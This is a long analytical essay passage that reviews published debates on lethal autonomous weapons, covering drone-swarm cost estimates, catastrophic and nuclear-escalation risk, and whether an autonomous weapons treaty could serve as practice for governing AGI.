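Scharre judged these assumptions questionable at best and at worst "completely fanciful". The US government was working on ways to jam, hack and shoot down small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he conceded that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nobody could prevent it because the technology was already too common. This also counts against a treaty, since a ban could not keep such weapons from terrorists and could only stop states from producing better ones in large numbers.

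Russell and several colleagues replied early in 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their central claim, that mass destruction by a small group is "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They also pointed out that the Switchblade, a small drone designed to attack people, was already being mass-produced. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they added that states might have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence against drones is difficult, and that terrorists could get hold of many drones and coordinate an attack.

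With autonomy, the supply of pilots no longer limits an attack, but an attacker still has to make the drones, transport them and get them past defences. An attack in Syria at about this time partly supports each side. Turchin cites a press report that 31 homemade drones, costing about $200 each, attacked a Russian base and caused millions of dollars of damage. Scharre had thought terrorists could not coordinate attacks with cheap equipment on a large scale. This attack did so with 31 drones, but it damaged a base, which is much less severe than a massacre in a city.

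The film had more than two million views when Scharre wrote, and the Future of Life Institute claimed in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) that it had more than 70 million by the time the institute released a second film.

### What an attack would cost

Aguirre quantified the scenario in the 2020 essay that also presented governing autonomous weapons as practice for governing AGI. He defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many others with very little support. A general who wants to kill 100,000 people with guns and tanks needs an army willing to do it, but someone with enough autonomous drones might not need one.

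His estimate takes four steps:

1. A factory might produce each drone for $100.
2. If half of the drones fail, each death takes two drones, or $200.
3. Doubling the figure to pay for delivery makes it $400 a death.
4. At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million.

Aguirre compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion over San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people. He put the price of a nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development. The drones would therefore be about as cost-effective as a warhead to make and use, and far cheaper to develop.

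Other published prices make nuclear weapons look cheaper. In a 2022 book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk cited estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If a $4.9 million bomb killed the 200,000 people in Aguirre's example, each death would cost about $25, excluding the aircraft and the nuclear programme. Maas and colleagues concluded that drone swarms would probably be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but might appeal to a state that couldn't obtain fissile material.

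Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew small drones carrying explosives in the war in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that they cost about $500 each and that 43 percent of his unit's sorties hit their target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, reported the same year that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. The table below applies Aguirre's formula to these figures, including his doubling for delivery.

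| Source of the figures | Price per drone | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost of 100,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's estimate | $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| Jajcay's price and hit rate | $500 | 43% | about $2,300 | about $230 million |
| Jajcay's price, Watling and Reynolds' lowest success rate | $500 | 20% | $5,000 | $500 million |

By these figures, Aguirre underestimated the cost by a factor of about 6 to 12. The true gap may be wider, because not every hit kills someone. Many of the drones in Ukraine attack vehicles, and a crew may need several drones to kill one soldier. But soldiers at the front expect drones and have jammers and shelter, which most civilians lack. Most of these drones also have human pilots, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a machine would choose its own targets.

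Many governments could afford even the highest figure in the table. Half a billion dollars is a lot for a terrorist group but a small part of a large country's defence budget. If mass drone attacks are unlikely, the reason must be something other than price.

### Range, shelter and factories

Bogosian gave several such reasons in his comments on Aguirre's essay, the first of which was the drones' limited range. He put the range of a $100 drone at only about 100 metres, while consumer drones that could fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. A large number of drones released from one place could threaten only the surrounding area, and an attacker who released them from many places would have to coordinate the launches.

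A swarm would also need half an hour to travel 10 kilometres across a city at 20 kilometres an hour, Bogosian's guess for the speed of a small drone among buildings. The first explosions would alert people nearby, and the warning would soon spread by phone. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and the rest would only have to take shelter until the drones' batteries ran out. If such attacks became a known threat, cities could prepare by covering pavements or installing defences in crowded places.

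His last objection was that building hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines would take a substantial industry, which no terrorist group has. He thought it unrealistic that an army would build such weapons and then lose them to terrorists. He also observed that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be developing the drones it showed.

Aguirre called the analysis speculative and said it assumed that attackers would make little technical progress while defenders protected every street and square. He added that even if the defences worked, people would have to pay for them and live with the fear. He agreed that small states were a greater danger than terrorists, but pointed out that arms makers export drones and that weapons sometimes pass from governments to militias. He also mentioned the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 UN report suggested that one side in Libya's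 civil war had used Kargus to hunt retreating fighters autonomously in 2020. The Kargu is the size of a dinner plate, larger than the film's drone, but it weakens Bogosian's claim that nobody was developing anything similar.

Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better attackers should also imagine better defenders. This is a reasonable long-run expectation, but a city would still be vulnerable in the years when attackers were ahead. Neither man had evidence about which side would improve faster.

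Maas and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, within a few years at most. They concluded that autonomous weapons on their own were unlikely to reach that threshold in the near term, partly because nobody made enough of them. A 2019 forecast put military purchases worldwide at about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone, so attacks that met the threshold might become possible if the whole civilian industry switched to making weapons, but that seemed very unlikely.

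The war in Ukraine has made this part of their argument out of date. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small explosive-carrying drones that year. The 2019 forecast covered larger, more expensive military aircraft, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But Ukraine's plan shows that a country at war can build up a drone industry within a few years, as Maas and colleagues had warned could happen. It also undermines Scharre's doubt that governments would mass-produce small lethal drones, although Ukraine bought them to fight an invading army, not to massacre civilians.

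Their other argument has held up better. States that want to destroy cities already have weapons for it, so a large drone swarm would add less to their power than you might expect from its size. Maas and colleagues quote the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thought swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not that of most modern nuclear weapons.

Selectivity may make drones more tempting to use, even if they are less destructive. Aguirre argued that an attacker could program them to kill members of one ethnic group, or people wearing a particular uniform, while leaving buildings and land intact. Russell added that a drone attack can grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line, while a nuclear attack crosses one with the first explosion. Maas and colleagues called for more research on mass repression and genocide. Bogosian doubted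 that precision makes governments much readier to go to war, because they decide mainly by national interest. His point applies to wars between states, but much less to a government that wants to kill part of its own population.

If the danger comes from the number of weapons, a treaty could set a minimum size for them. Russell described a meeting at Max Tegmark's house in 2019 where supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed banning only those below a certain weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had used a similar rule, prohibiting exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Under the ban discussed in 2019, major powers could keep their autonomous submarines and tanks, but nobody could legally build swarms of tiny drones. Russell thought this would be better than nothing but far from ideal, since it would accept in practice that machines may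 decide whom to kill. It might satisfy people who worry only about mass killing, but it would not satisfy those who object to machine killing on principle.

### Could drones end humanity?

In 2018, Turchin asked what would have to be true for autonomous weapons to threaten humanity's existence. He was responding to the complaint that *Slaughterbots* distracted people from the real risk, self-improving AI, and to the view of some people in AI safety that autonomous weapons could never pose such a threat.

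He began with a deliberately crude calculation. At $30 each, one drone for each of ten billion people (the world population, rounded up) would cost $300 billion, even if every drone worked and delivery cost nothing. He assumed that no superpower would pay more than $100 billion for such a weapon, so the price per drone would have to fall to $10. He thought mass production could eventually bring it down to about $1.30.

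A low price would not be enough. Turchin converted each common objection into a condition that would have to hold:

- Superintelligence would have to arrive several years later than the simpler AI that the drones need, since otherwise it would be the greater danger.
- The drones, or larger aircraft carrying them, would have to travel more than a thousand kilometres.
- Defences would have to lag behind the attackers.
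- A state would have to build a huge drone army that could attack civilians everywhere, perhaps during a world war or an arms race, and then lose control of it or order it to attack everyone.

Turchin thought human extinction through drones was technically possible but unlikely, and put the chance at about 1 percent. He did not derive that number from the conditions, so it is best read as a personal judgement. His analysis also suggests that the last survivors, such as people on remote islands and in submarines, would be the hardest to kill, and an attack that missed a few thousand of them might not end humanity. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilization in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

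Turchin also argued that if a state had already built an enormous robotic army, an AI would not need to be very intelligent to threaten everyone, because a simple program or a mistaken order could turn the army against all humans. He therefore thought that the opposition between the two dangers was disappearing. This follows only if such an army exists, and none did when he wrote. His argument gives people who fear AI a reason to oppose very large robotic armies, but it does not apply to the anti-missile guns and small stocks of loitering munitions that states already had.

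### Saved soldiers and more frequent wars

Autonomous weapons could also cause a catastrophe by making war more likely. A machine that replaces a soldier may save the soldier's life, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes removing people from the battlefield in large numbers as the goal of newer systems. But if governments risk fewer of their own soldiers, they may fight more often. Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* makes this argument on the grounds that the loss of life in war has sometimes encouraged governments to negotiate instead.

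Bogosian had tried to weigh the two effects in 2017 with a model he had written as an undergraduate. He assumed, based on a 1989 study, that half of all war deaths are civilian. In his model, replacing soldiers with machines raises total deaths if states value the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the total cost of war, and reduces them if states value it at less.

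The effect on total deaths depends heavily on what share of the dead are civilians. If half of the dead are soldiers and machines replace all soldiers, each war kills half as many people, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than twice as common. If 80 percent of the dead are civilians, each war still kills 80 percent as many people, so total deaths rise if the number of wars grows by more than a quarter.

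The model also assumes that machines fight about as well as the soldiers they replace, that governments weigh losses consistently, and that civilians are in no more danger from machines than from soldiers. Russell questioned the more basic idea that wars between robots would spare human lives. If they did, he wrote, countries could settle their disputes by playing tiddlywinks. He believed that wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction, and a government that has lost only machines may not have reached that point.

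Bogosian argued that campaigners had not shown that autonomous weapons would do harm overall. He did not claim that his model proved they would save lives. He thought their overall effect could be good or bad, with more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions. He also pointed out that remotely controlled vehicles protect soldiers just as well, so banning only autonomous weapons would leave much of the incentive to go to war.

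### The risk of nuclear war

Aguirre answered that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh all the soldiers' lives that machines could save. Suppose that *N* soldiers would die and that a nuclear war, which would kill *W* people, has a probability of *p*. The expected number of deaths is *N* + *pW*. If machines replace the soldiers and save all *N*, but raise the probability of nuclear war by *d*, the expected number of deaths becomes (*p* + *d*)*W*. The machines therefore increase expected deaths when *d* × *W* is greater than *N*.

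Aguirre used 1 to 7 billion deaths in the first year for *W* and cited estimates of *p* from about 0.5 to 20 percent over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised *p* by a tenth of its value, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 and about 150 million.

In his comments on the essay, Bogosian put *N* at about 650,000 lives saved over 30 years. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and automation would save that many lives if it cut those deaths by 25 percent. Dividing *N* by *W* gives the break-even value of *d*.

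| Deaths in a nuclear war | Break-even increase in probability | Share of a 0.5% baseline | Share of a 20% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.065 percentage points | 13% | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.009 percentage points | 1.9% | 0.05% |

With a baseline of 20 percent and a billion deaths, a rise to 20.065 percent would offset all the lives that Bogosian expected automation to save. Aguirre's increase of a tenth is far above the break-even value in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which combines the lowest baseline with the lowest death toll, it adds 500,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 650,000 lives saved.

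Bogosian accepted much of this. He thought the most likely values were a baseline risk of about 10 percent and a death toll of about 4 billion. With those values, raising the risk by a tenth, to 11 percent, would mean 40 million more expected deaths, roughly 60 times the number of lives automation would save. He thought an increase that large was too pessimistic, but conceded that nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had been discussing.

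The result depends on how deadly a nuclear war would be. Maas and colleagues report that the US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. With that figure for *W*, break-even rises to 0.23 percentage points, nearly half of Aguirre's lowest baseline. Maas and colleagues also cite models suggesting that smoke from a war with 100 nuclear weapons could damage harvests enough to put up to 2 billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists dispute these models.

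If autonomous weapons instead *lowered* the chance of a billion-death nuclear war by 0.065 percentage points, they would save another 650,000 lives by the same formula. The calculation shows that the weapons' effect on nuclear risk probably matters more than the soldiers they save, but it leaves open whether *d* is positive or negative, and therefore whether the weapons are harmful.

Aguirre had reasons to think it positive. An army wants its own weapons to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. When autonomous weapons fight each other, commanders therefore have an incentive to make them less predictable and faster to react. This could cause a flash war that nobody could stop in time. Scharre, who had dismissed *Slaughterbots*, agreed on this point. Aguirre quotes Scharre's dissertation, which concluded that widespread deployment of fully autonomous weapons was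 likely to "undermine stability" because of unintended attacks.

Bogosian had reasons to think it was negative. A clash in which only machines are lost should be easier to settle, because a government can accept money for a destroyed machine but not for dead soldiers. He also asked how the same weapons could dangerously escalate a conflict and yet seem safe enough that governments would be tempted to use them. Both can be true, because a leader may notice that no soldiers are at risk and overlook the chance that the other side will retaliate.

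War games offer some evidence for both arguments. In one that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), security professionals playing through crises escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. These results are compatible, since the first concerns the speed of machines and the second concerns reactions to their loss. But the players knew that nobody would die, and neither study's findings can be converted into a probability of nuclear war. They suggest that *d* has a positive and a negative part, without showing which is larger. Because the break-even values are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, that uncertainty is too great for the formula to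 settle the question.

### AI near nuclear weapons

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke thought that the greater danger lay in AI in and around nuclear forces. They distinguished several routes to nuclear war. A government may escalate on purpose because it believes it has an advantage. It may also act on false information, suffer an accident, or react to an attack that a third party has staged. They described six ways in which AI could make these more likely:

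- Software could authorise a launch or choose targets. Few states seem to want this, and American officials have said that a human will always take part in the decision. But the Soviet Union did build Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could launch its missiles if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin.
- AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. The mere belief that a rival has such systems could push them to act in haste.
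- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids or intelligence networks.
- False information generated by AI could mislead leaders about what was happening.
- AI could help attackers break into nuclear command systems, or make an ordinary cyberattack look like an attempt to do so.
- Autonomous vessels could track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A country that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to strike first.

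A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of this list. Launch software and forged intelligence are not weapons that select and attack targets, and a vessel that follows submarines may be unarmed. A treaty could still slow some conflicts if it kept humans in control of attacks near nuclear forces.

This complicates the claim that FLI's campaign was work on catastrophic risk. The campaign concentrated on anti-personnel weapons, whose direct effects would probably fall short of a global catastrophe. Aguirre's strongest argument applied to weapons of every kind, including machines that fight other machines, most of which FLI did not propose to ban. But he also suggested that countries agree on human control of the weapons they left legal and on limits to their spread. Such rules would address the risk of nuclear war more directly than a ban on small drones would.

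People who care most about extinction may still rank AI alignment higher. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives a nuclear war that kills more than 90 percent of the population, although other researchers fear that such a loss could lead to a slower decline and eventual extinction.

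## 2020: the argument that governing weapons is practice for governing AGI

In his November 2020 essay, Aguirre also gave people who put alignment first a reason to care about autonomous weapons. He argued that governing these weapons is a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI. If so, a weapons treaty would reduce the danger from AGI even if the weapons never caused a global catastrophe, and working on it would not be a distraction.

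Aguirre posted *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* on two forums, and readers challenged its rehearsal argument on both. On LessWrong, the main critics were two people he addressed as Ben and Oliver, probably Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who helped run the site. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the main critic was Bogosian, who had argued against campaigning three years earlier.

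### What weapons and AGI have in common

The rehearsal argument has three steps: autonomous weapons and AGI pose similar problems; weapons are the easiest of these problems for military powers to agree on; and the institutions needed to govern AGI will not arise on their own, so governments should start building them now by working on an easier problem.

For the first step, Aguirre listed several parallels:

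- Countries and companies may race to build either technology, because each fears what will happen if it comes second.
- Governments will probably get involved in AGI and armies may do so, while both are certain to be involved in weapons.
- Developers of both have reasons to keep their work secret.
- Both raise hard questions about who is responsible for what a machine does.
- Both can behave unpredictably and escape human control.
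- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

The parallel about control is weaker than the one about races. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the damage a weapon can do is limited by the destructive power it had at launch. A drone with a single explosive charge can kill the wrong person, but it cannot get a second charge by itself. A misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous largely because it could acquire more power after its release. Losing control of a weapon is therefore usually a smaller and shorter problem, unless it happens during a crisis and people escalate.

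Obedience is a closer parallel between autonomous weapons and AGI. A weapon that follows every order will also follow illegal ones, so an army that replaces its soldiers with such weapons loses the protection of soldiers who would refuse. But if a weapon can refuse orders, its commander may be unable to stop it. The designers of AGI face the same choice. A system that always accepts correction will serve whoever controls it, while one that resists bad instructions may also resist good ones. Aguirre thought making a weapon lawful might be so much harder than making it effective that only AGI could do it.

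Bogosian agreed that military AI could be useful practice for developing AGI safely, so he opposed a complete ban on autonomous weapons, which he thought would remove the chance to learn how to make dangerous machines safe. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone proposed banning all of them, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones. The opportunity he saw was for rival powers to agree on which decisions people may hand over to machines, and then to enforce that agreement.

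The two sides were talking about different skills. Engineers learn by building and testing systems, while diplomats learn by negotiating limits and checking that others keep them. A weapons ban gives practice only in diplomacy, which is more useful to someone who thinks governments will have to stop AGI than to someone who expects engineers to make it safe.

### The easiest agreement among military powers

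Organisations such as the OECD, the European Union and international standards bodies already worked on AI governance, but Aguirre observed that they tend to leave out military questions on purpose because agreement is easier without them. National interest and military power would be central to the most dangerous kind of AGI race, so these organisations were getting no practice with the hardest part of governing AGI.

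Aguirre had several reasons for thinking that states could agree on rules for these weapons. When leading AI researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines for AI, the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support. In one public survey, 61 percent opposed using the weapons and 22 percent favoured it, and in a European poll 73 percent supported a treaty. Aguirre acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned both polls, and that another study had found such opinions easy to change. He added that few if any companies were making money from the weapons a treaty might prohibit.

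One reader of Aguirre's essay mentioned a survey in which AI researchers were much more positive about working for the US Department of Defense than public debate suggested. The reply was that the survey had not asked directly about autonomous weapons and that very few people had answered it. Researchers can also gladly accept the department's money for disaster relief work while refusing to build killer drones, so the survey result is compatible with opposition to autonomous weapons.

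Bogosian doubted that weapons were the easiest subject for states to coordinate on, because defence companies might begin to lobby for them and governments would put national security first. He thought coordination would be easier on civilian AI, supercomputers or internet connections. He conceded that AI weapons looked relatively easy at the time, but said this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Aguirre answered that hardly anyone cared about a treaty on internet connections, and that the point was to show that states could agree on something that matters to their armies.

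This reply exposes a problem for the rehearsal argument. Armies readily give up weapons they do not need, so an agreement to do so is little evidence of whether they would give up AGI. An agreement on weapons they badly want would be a much better precedent but much harder to get. Aguirre tried to compromise by starting with small anti-personnel drones, which he thought were open to abuse and offered major powers little advantage.

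That judgement was easier to defend in 2020 than after Ukraine began buying small explosive drones by the million. Jamming can cut a pilot's radio link to such a drone, which gives armies a strong reason to let it finish the attack by itself. Bogosian's prediction has held up better so far. The Future of Life Institute reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty. If states do eventually agree, they will be giving up more than they would have in 2020, so the precedent will be worth more.

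### What if AGI comes from a company?

Ben expected a weapons treaty to improve neither the military use of machine learning nor the development of AGI. He thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from attempts to do science and engineering or to create profitable services, and he did not see why a treaty about warfare would be the right tool for that case.

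Aguirre agreed that AGI might well come from the private sector, with armies and governments playing a minor part. In that case, he wrote, governing weapons would be a less relevant precedent, and international work at bodies such as the OECD would matter more. But nobody knew which would happen, so he wanted to prepare for both.

Ben's figure alone does little to weaken the argument, because it leaves up to a 70 percent chance that AGI comes about in some other way. His objection has become stronger since then. Companies that sell AI services to the public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have developed many of the leading systems, and a treaty that regulates only weapons would not restrict their research.

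Governments might still be involved even if companies developed AGI. If the United States and China came to see their companies' models as military assets, an agreement to restrain those companies would need the consent of many of the same officials who negotiate over weapons. Their experience would only partly carry over, because diplomats in Geneva practise bargaining with rivals over military technology but do not learn how to inspect a data centre or decide whether an AI system is too dangerous to develop further.

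### What a human at the button would change

A common proposal is to keep a human "in the loop" for every attack. Ben thought this would prevent almost none of the problems, because an official could press "confirm" every time without understanding the trade-offs the machine was making.

Suppose a system proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift and an officer needs five minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 50 hours. If a rule requires only human approval, one officer can approve all 600, at one a minute. Requiring a proper check would force the army to use five officers or limit the system to 120 targets per shift. The objection therefore holds against a badly worded rule, but better wording could meet it if someone could find out how long the officers took over each check.

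Ben also doubted that anyone could word such a rule well. He took Aguirre to mean that governments should begin with the obvious cases, as a country with no drug laws might first ban the sale of deadly poisons and work out the rules for medicines later. Ben thought a rule on autonomous weapons was more like ordering social networks not to show fake news, which sounds simple, though nobody can say exactly where the line is. He wanted campaigners to write a workable proposal before they started a campaign, and expected a campaign without one to do more harm than good.

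Aguirre accepted that outlawing fake news would not work, but argued that people who try to solve a hard problem may find something that does. He said that when FLI had brought experts together to discuss weapons, they had produced "all sorts of good ideas". His essay linked to one such set of recommendations, from a meeting of technical experts who held very different views. It also proposed measures beyond human approval, including ways to trace attacks to those responsible and outright bans on well-defined classes of weapon. A complete ban on small anti-personnel drones, for example, would not depend on how carefully an officer checks targets.

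Another LessWrong commenter feared that any such ban would only delay the inevitable. The commenter argued that universities, makers of farm drones and Amazon were all working on the same navigation software as arms companies, perhaps with more success, and that anyone could then tie a handgun or a small bomb to a quadcopter with string. Aguirre replied that no amateur would build a drone weapon of mass destruction, and that a treaty could still prevent an open arms race between major powers, which would produce far more capable weapons. The commenter's point shows that a weapons ban might be harder to police than limits on AGI, at least while the most capable AI systems need enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide.

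### Is goodwill finite?

Ben was concerned that even a useless treaty would do harm, because it would use up all the goodwill that countries and companies had for global regulation and leave none for AGI. This is a version of the distraction claim in which the scarce resource is goodwill.

Aguirre expected each international agreement to make the next one easier by creating precedents and procedures, and he saw no basis for thinking that goodwill towards such agreements is finite. He allowed that treaties might instead be like domestic laws, for which a party has limited political capital. If he had to choose between a weapons treaty and a sensible treaty on powerful AI, he would choose the one on AI, but he doubted that anyone would face that choice.

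The Cold War gives his view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The gaps between these treaties did not steadily lengthen, as one would expect if each treaty used up goodwill. But relations between the two countries were improving for much of this period, so the treaties may have resulted from better relations rather than from earlier treaties. There is clearer evidence that skills carry over, since people who worked on the landmine ban later worked against killer robots.

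In a later comment, Ben said he had meant the goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He believed that the US Food and Drug Administration and the boards that approve medical research do great damage, and that people in those fields often treat them as adversaries as a result. He argued that a pointless and costly rule on military machine learning would lead AI companies to expect more such rules and resist later ones.

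Aguirre's argument that agreements lead to more agreements does not resolve this, because governments can become more cooperative while companies become less so. A treaty that affects only arms manufacturers would give AI laboratories little cause for resentment, but the more AI companies sell to armed forces, the more likely a bad weapons treaty is to antagonise the companies that an AGI treaty would have to restrain. Neither Ben nor Aguirre had evidence about how companies had reacted to earlier arms-control treaties.

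### Whether credibility carries over

Oliver was more concerned about the campaigners' reputation. He thought most new regulation does more harm than good, so anyone who asks for more has a duty to analyse the downsides first. He had not seen FLI do this. He had seen it run viral campaigns with satirical videos and publish blog posts with strong rhetoric and little analysis. He compared FLI's writing to that of the environmental movement, which he blamed for slowing economic growth.

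He thought this would affect work on AI alignment because FLI and others worked on both. Legislators would trust people to propose good rules on AGI only if those people had not proposed bad or unnecessary rules before. Autonomous weapons were therefore, in his view, a poor subject to practise on, since a mistake would damage the campaigners' credibility on AGI, which mattered more.

Aguirre replied that some policy always exists. The social media industry took its present form because of the US copyright law of 1998, and without the Food and Drug Administration, lawsuits and private testing companies would govern medicines. Armies will likewise have some policy on autonomous weapons. An international agreement makes better policies possible, because few countries would give up a weapon on their own. He doubted that those policies would be better without advice from groups like FLI.

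Oliver was not persuaded, saying it is easy enough to tell a world with more regulation from one with less. Aguirre argued that arms-control treaties are the right comparison, since they are agreements between armed forces rather than limits on free industry. Oliver thought treaties and domestic laws fail for similar reasons, since both have to be simple, easy to check, and workable between parties who do not trust each other.

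But a treaty on AGI would have to meet the same requirements. If agreements of this kind cannot work, Oliver's objection counts against the AGI treaty too, and governments might as well find that out on a less important subject. His point about reputation is more specific to the weapons campaign. He worked in the same field as FLI and trusted it less because of its style, so the campaign somewhat damaged FLI's reputation among people worried about existential risk. It may not have done so among legislators and diplomats, who are used to dramatic campaigns and may not share his dislike of regulation.

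### Landmines, germs and outer space

Bogosian asked whether the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, had taught anyone much that would help with AGI. The treaty seemed a fair test of the argument because some mines count as simple autonomous weapons. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was the better comparison and had taught governments something about managing a dangerous technology. He believed both agreements had done good.

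Judging the comparison requires knowing what keeps a treaty in force. Aguirre had written that a weapons agreement would set a precedent by recognising that cooperation serves every participant's interests. A reader objected that recognising this is not enough, because in a prisoner's dilemma both sides know they would be better off if neither built the weapon, but each would do better still by building it alone. Aguirre apologised for the unclear wording.

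The more useful a weapon is, the more reliable inspections have to be to deter cheating. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, an arms race 1, and being the only country with the weapon 4. If one country cheats, the other discovers it with probability *q* and builds the weapon too. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than restraint if *q* is above one third. If having the weapon alone is worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9*q*, and *q* must be above about 78 percent for restraint to be worth more.

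| | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Ottawa Treaty (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | No inspectorate; members can complain to the UN Security Council | No inspectorate; members report every year and can request a fact-finding mission |
| Military value | Low for nuclear powers, since germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side | Moderate, since mines are a cheap way to defend a border |
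| Major powers | The United States, Russia and China are members | All three have stayed out |
| Compliance | The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years | Members destroyed tens of millions of mines; five European members moved to leave in 2025 |

Aguirre's comparison fits because the major powers joined the Biological Weapons Convention and because the peaceful uses of the technology look much like the forbidden ones. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and drone navigation software and AGI have the same overlap between peaceful and military uses. But the Soviet programme shows how easily a determined government can cheat when nobody inspects it. The world survived that violation because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a major war. If one country secretly built a misaligned superintelligence, that single violation could cause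 a catastrophe.

Landmines better illustrate what happens when a weapon's military value rises. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to withdraw from the mine ban treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided that they might need mines to defend their borders. This supports Bogosian's 2017 argument that arms control works only for weapons that countries do not really need.

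IEEE Spectrum's *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to an opponent of the ban, describes the bans on biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space as fairly successful. It adds that stigma has limited the use of landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons, although some states broke those bans or never joined. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited nuclear missiles, which both valued highly, once satellites let each count the other's launchers. An agreement on AGI would resemble those missile treaties more than the bans on mines or biological weapons, because the military stakes would be high and each side would insist on verifying the other's compliance.

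A treaty on autonomous weapons would offer little practice in this kind of checking. A drone with a human pilot can look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and an army can change one into the other with new software. One reader of Aguirre's essay worried that countries would not trust each other because these weapons seemed easier to develop in secret than chemical or nuclear ones.

Bogosian and Aguirre also disagreed about what campaigners should do before a treaty exists. Bogosian thought stigmatising the weapons in English-speaking countries would in effect make those countries give them up unilaterally. Aguirre answered that a government must be willing to renounce something before it can agree with others to do so. Bogosian accepted this but added that a government must also be willing to build the weapon if it wants to pressure a rival to negotiate.

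Oliver and another commenter argued about the Outer Space Treaty, which Aguirre had praised as almost entirely good. Oliver had interviewed legal experts about it and came away thinking that nobody knew what it meant. He believed that it had probably helped to keep weapons out of space but now prevented companies from owning and mining asteroids. The other commenter blamed governments for failing to update the 1967 treaty, and asked how a breakdown of the treaty talks, only five years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, could have led to a better outcome. Oliver did not accept this excuse, because anyone who writes a law can predict that later governments will find it hard to repeal. His warning applies even more to AI, which changes so quickly that a treaty's definitions could be out of date within a few years.

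### How a weapons race could affect the race to AGI

Aguirre hoped that avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons would help countries avoid one over AGI. A reader recommended *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build AGI. Bogosian had cited the same model in 2017 for its result that secrecy makes the race safer. The model could also be used to study how a weapons race might make AGI more dangerous.

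Each team in the model gets its capability by chance, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its speed equals its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins and builds AGI. The winner's safety is the probability that all goes well, and otherwise disaster strikes everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

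If two teams know everything about each other's capabilities and one leads by *g*, the follower can overtake a leader that chooses safety *s* only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *g*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *g* to the follower, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *g*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below *g*/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

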